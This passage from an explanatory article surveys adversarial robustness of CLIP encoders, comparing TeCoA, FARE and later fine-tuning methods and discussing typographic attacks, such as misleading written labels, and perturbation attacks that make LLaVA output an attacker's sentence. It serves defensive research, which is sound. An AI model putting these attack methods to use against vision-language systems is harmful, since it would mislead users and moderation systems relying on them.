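This pulls the embedding of the altered picture towards the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered picture. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small distance between a picture's new and old embeddings also keeps the picture's similarities to texts nearly the same. If d is that distance and L is the length of the longer embedding, no similarity can change by more than 2d/L. If, for illustration, L were 10 and d were 0.1, similarities could change by at most 0.02, so "apple" at 0.27 in the earlier example would still score higher than "iPod" at 0.22.

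For a fair comparison, both methods were trained for two passes through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table gives percent accuracy on unaltered images and under attack at 2/255. The average covers 13 test sets other than ImageNet, including the two rendition sets.

| Encoder | ImageNet-R | Attacked | ImageNet-Sketch | Attacked | Average | Attacked |
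| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 87.9 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 0.1 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, ε = 2/255 | 80.1 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 45.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 |
| FARE, ε = 2/255 | 85.5 | 56.5 | 59.7 | 38.3 | 67.0 | 43.1 |
| TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 54.2 | 43.0 | 54.2 | 42.3 |
| FARE, ε = 4/255 | 80.2 | 61.6 | 56.7 | 41.6 | 61.1 | 45.9 |

FARE loses less accuracy than TeCoA on unaltered pictures, and the two are about equally robust on average. With ε = 2/255, FARE loses 2.4 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R and nothing on ImageNet-Sketch. Even under attack, all four robust encoders classify more renditions correctly than an unattacked ResNet-101, the supervised model in OpenAI's 2021 comparison.

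Accuracy falls much more on other tasks. TeCoA at 2/255 lowered accuracy on car models from 77.9% to 50.1%, and both methods cut accuracy on satellite images by more than half. Robustness also declines quickly as the attack grows. At 4/255, the best average among the four encoders is 32.4%.

The drop in accuracy on renditions may have little to do with the adversarial perturbations. Fine-tuning with TeCoA at 2/255 raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered ImageNet-R accuracy to 80.1%. Wortsman and colleagues saw a similar effect from ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) likewise interprets higher accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset as a sign that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models have overfitted to it.

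Adversarial training can even help supervised models recognise renditions. Taori and colleagues describe one that gained 5.7 points on ImageNet-R with adversarial training. CLIP had less to gain because it already recognised most renditions.

The new encoders also protected LLaVA, whose language model was not retrained. Under attacks at 2/255, the attacker's sentence never appeared in LLaVA's answers. Under attacks at 4/255, it appeared in 2% to 3% of cases with the encoders trained at 2/255, and never with those trained at 4/255.

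### Newer methods

Later methods mostly try to keep more of the original CLIP. Wang et al., in *Pre-Trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keep the model's output on attacked pictures close to that of the pre-trained model. They report average gains of 4.99% under attack and 8.72% on unaltered pictures over the best earlier method. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes the model the way CLIP was first trained, using the contrastive loss on captioned web pictures instead of ImageNet and its class names. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) limits how far each picture's representation may drift and adjusts the limit for each picture.

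*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports the clearest recent gain over FARE, with 6.4% higher accuracy under attack on average over 15 test sets. But the main comparison uses an attack size of ε = 1/255, half the smallest in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests.

It is hard to say which method is best, because results depend on the perturbation size, the training data and how carefully researchers tune competing methods. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that one competing method was developed in experiments on images of only 64 by 64 pixels and does worse when trained on ImageNet with the same settings. *AGFT* (2026) had to adjust the learning rate of another method for a similar reason.

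The attack used in training may also be too weak. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that perturbations computed against simple class descriptions may fail to fool CLIP when the descriptions are richer. An encoder trained on images perturbed this way becomes less robust. The paper reports that computing the attacks against richer descriptions improved results on 16 test sets.

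### Does this training help against written words?

There seems to be no published test of adversarially trained CLIP encoders on the standard photographs with misleading notes. Hufe and colleagues don't include training against small perturbations in their list of earlier defences against typographic attacks. Westerhoff and colleagues cite the closest evidence, a result in which an adversarially trained CLIP encoder made LLaVA more robust to several attacks, including added text.

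Such an effect is plausible because the training seems to make the encoder worse at reading. With FARE at 4/255, LLaVA's score on the reading questions of TextVQA fell by about a quarter, from 37.1 to 27.6, while its score on general questions fell by only 8%. With TeCoA at 4/255, the scores fell by 44% and 15%. An encoder that reads less well may be harder to mislead with words, as the CLIP models trained on pictures without text were. If so, the protection would be a side effect of poorer vision, and large, clear letters might still mislead the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues have released their encoders, so anyone could test this by running them on SCAM or RTA-100.

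### Average accuracy and attackers

A test set like ImageNet-R measures how often a model is right on pictures that somebody collected without regard to that model. An attacker looks for the pictures it gets wrong. Let correct(z) be 1 if the model classifies picture z correctly and 0 otherwise. Then

average accuracy = mean over x of correct(x)

accuracy under attack = mean over x of [ min over allowed z of correct(z) ]

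A model can be much less accurate when an attacker picks the change to each picture than when the change is random, even if each change is fairly harmless. Suppose an attacker can choose among ten notes, each of which misleads the model on 20% of pictures, independently of the others. With a random note, the model is right 80% of the time. If the attacker can try all ten on each picture, the model withstands them all on only about 11% of pictures (0.8¹⁰).

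Most tests of typographic attacks also measure average rather than worst-case performance. SCAM uses one ordinary word per scene, so the average loss of 26 points on it probably understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. ImageNet-Atr, from Cao and colleagues, comes closer to a worst-case test because it uses confusing class names. But it uses the same name for every picture of a class, and that name may not be the most damaging one for a particular picture or for another model.

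An attacker whose first label fails needs little skill to try another. Noever and Miller Noever (2021) made typographic attacks on CLIP by hand in *Reading Isn't Believing*. On a picture of a Model T car, a small "bike" label made CLIP less certain but didn't change its answer, while larger labels reading "mountain bike" and "oxcart" did change it. In another example, black letters worked where red ones had failed. These are single pictures, but they show how a test with one word in one style can make a model look safe when the next attempt would succeed.

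ImageNet-A shows how quickly a fixed set of difficult pictures goes out of date. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to select its pictures scored near chance on it. For better models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. The set was hard mainly for that ResNet-50 and weaker models, whereas an attacker would collect new pictures for each new model.

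Robustness to one kind of change also poorly predicts robustness to another. Among the supervised models that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was almost uncorrelated with robustness to adversarial perturbations (r = −0.05) and only weakly correlated with robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur (r = 0.24). Adversarially trained models did have higher effective robustness on video frames, where a model has to give the same answer for nearly identical pictures. But adversarial training also lowered their accuracy, so ordinary models still did better on one of the two video sets.

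Accuracy under attack can overstate a model's robustness, because researchers can't check every allowed picture. They can only report accuracy against the attacks they tried, and a better attack can only lower the figure. Schlarmann and colleagues' attack on LLaVA was much less successful with 500 steps than with 10,000, so a shorter test would have made the model look safer than it is.

Average accuracy is still useful when nobody is trying to cause errors. For sorting a museum's drawings, for example, CLIP's score on renditions is the relevant figure. But in content moderation, people whose pictures the system blocks have a reason to look for errors, and average accuracy is a poor guide to how often they will find one.

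### Is the written word a wrong answer?

Some researchers, including Fort in *Pixels still beat text*, doubt that a typographic attack is an adversarial attack in the usual sense. One argument for this view is that the apple example is ambiguous. The picture contains both the fruit and the word "iPod", so if a user offers only the labels "apple" and "iPod", either answer is defensible.

Users sometimes want a classifier to identify the words or drawings on an object. Noever and Miller Noever point to company logos, which often don't match the objects that carry them. An airliner with a kangaroo on it is still an airliner, but someone searching for the Qantas logo would want the classifier to recognize the kangaroo. If a classifier receives only a picture and a list of names, its input doesn't show which answer the user wants.

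The objection is much weaker when the task is clearly about the object. The linear probe that OpenAI attacked in 2021 was trained only on ImageNet's object labels, so its task did not reward naming a written word for its own sake, yet the attacks worked. In Hufe and colleagues' medical tests, misleading text lowered accuracy even though the question was whether a skin lesion was a melanoma.

When a typographic attack fools CLIP, the model often still encodes the information needed for the right answer. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tested this on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of 19 categories of everyday objects with words on sticky notes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal vector into many separate features. Suppressing the features linked to added text in CLIP's last layer raised accuracy from 54%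 to 79%. Defense-Prefix, the learned word in the class descriptions, raised it to 83%, and both together raised it to 88%.

The Defense-Prefix result partly supports the objection, since changing only the class descriptions corrected most of the errors, as one would expect if the original descriptions had been ambiguous. On RTA-100, however, accuracy rose only from 66% to 73%, with or without the autoencoder. A warning in the prompt also failed to help the chatbots in Westerhoff and colleagues' tests, although GPT-4o nearly always chose the object in the same photographs. The photographs were therefore clear enough to answer correctly, and ambiguity can't be the main reason the other models failed.
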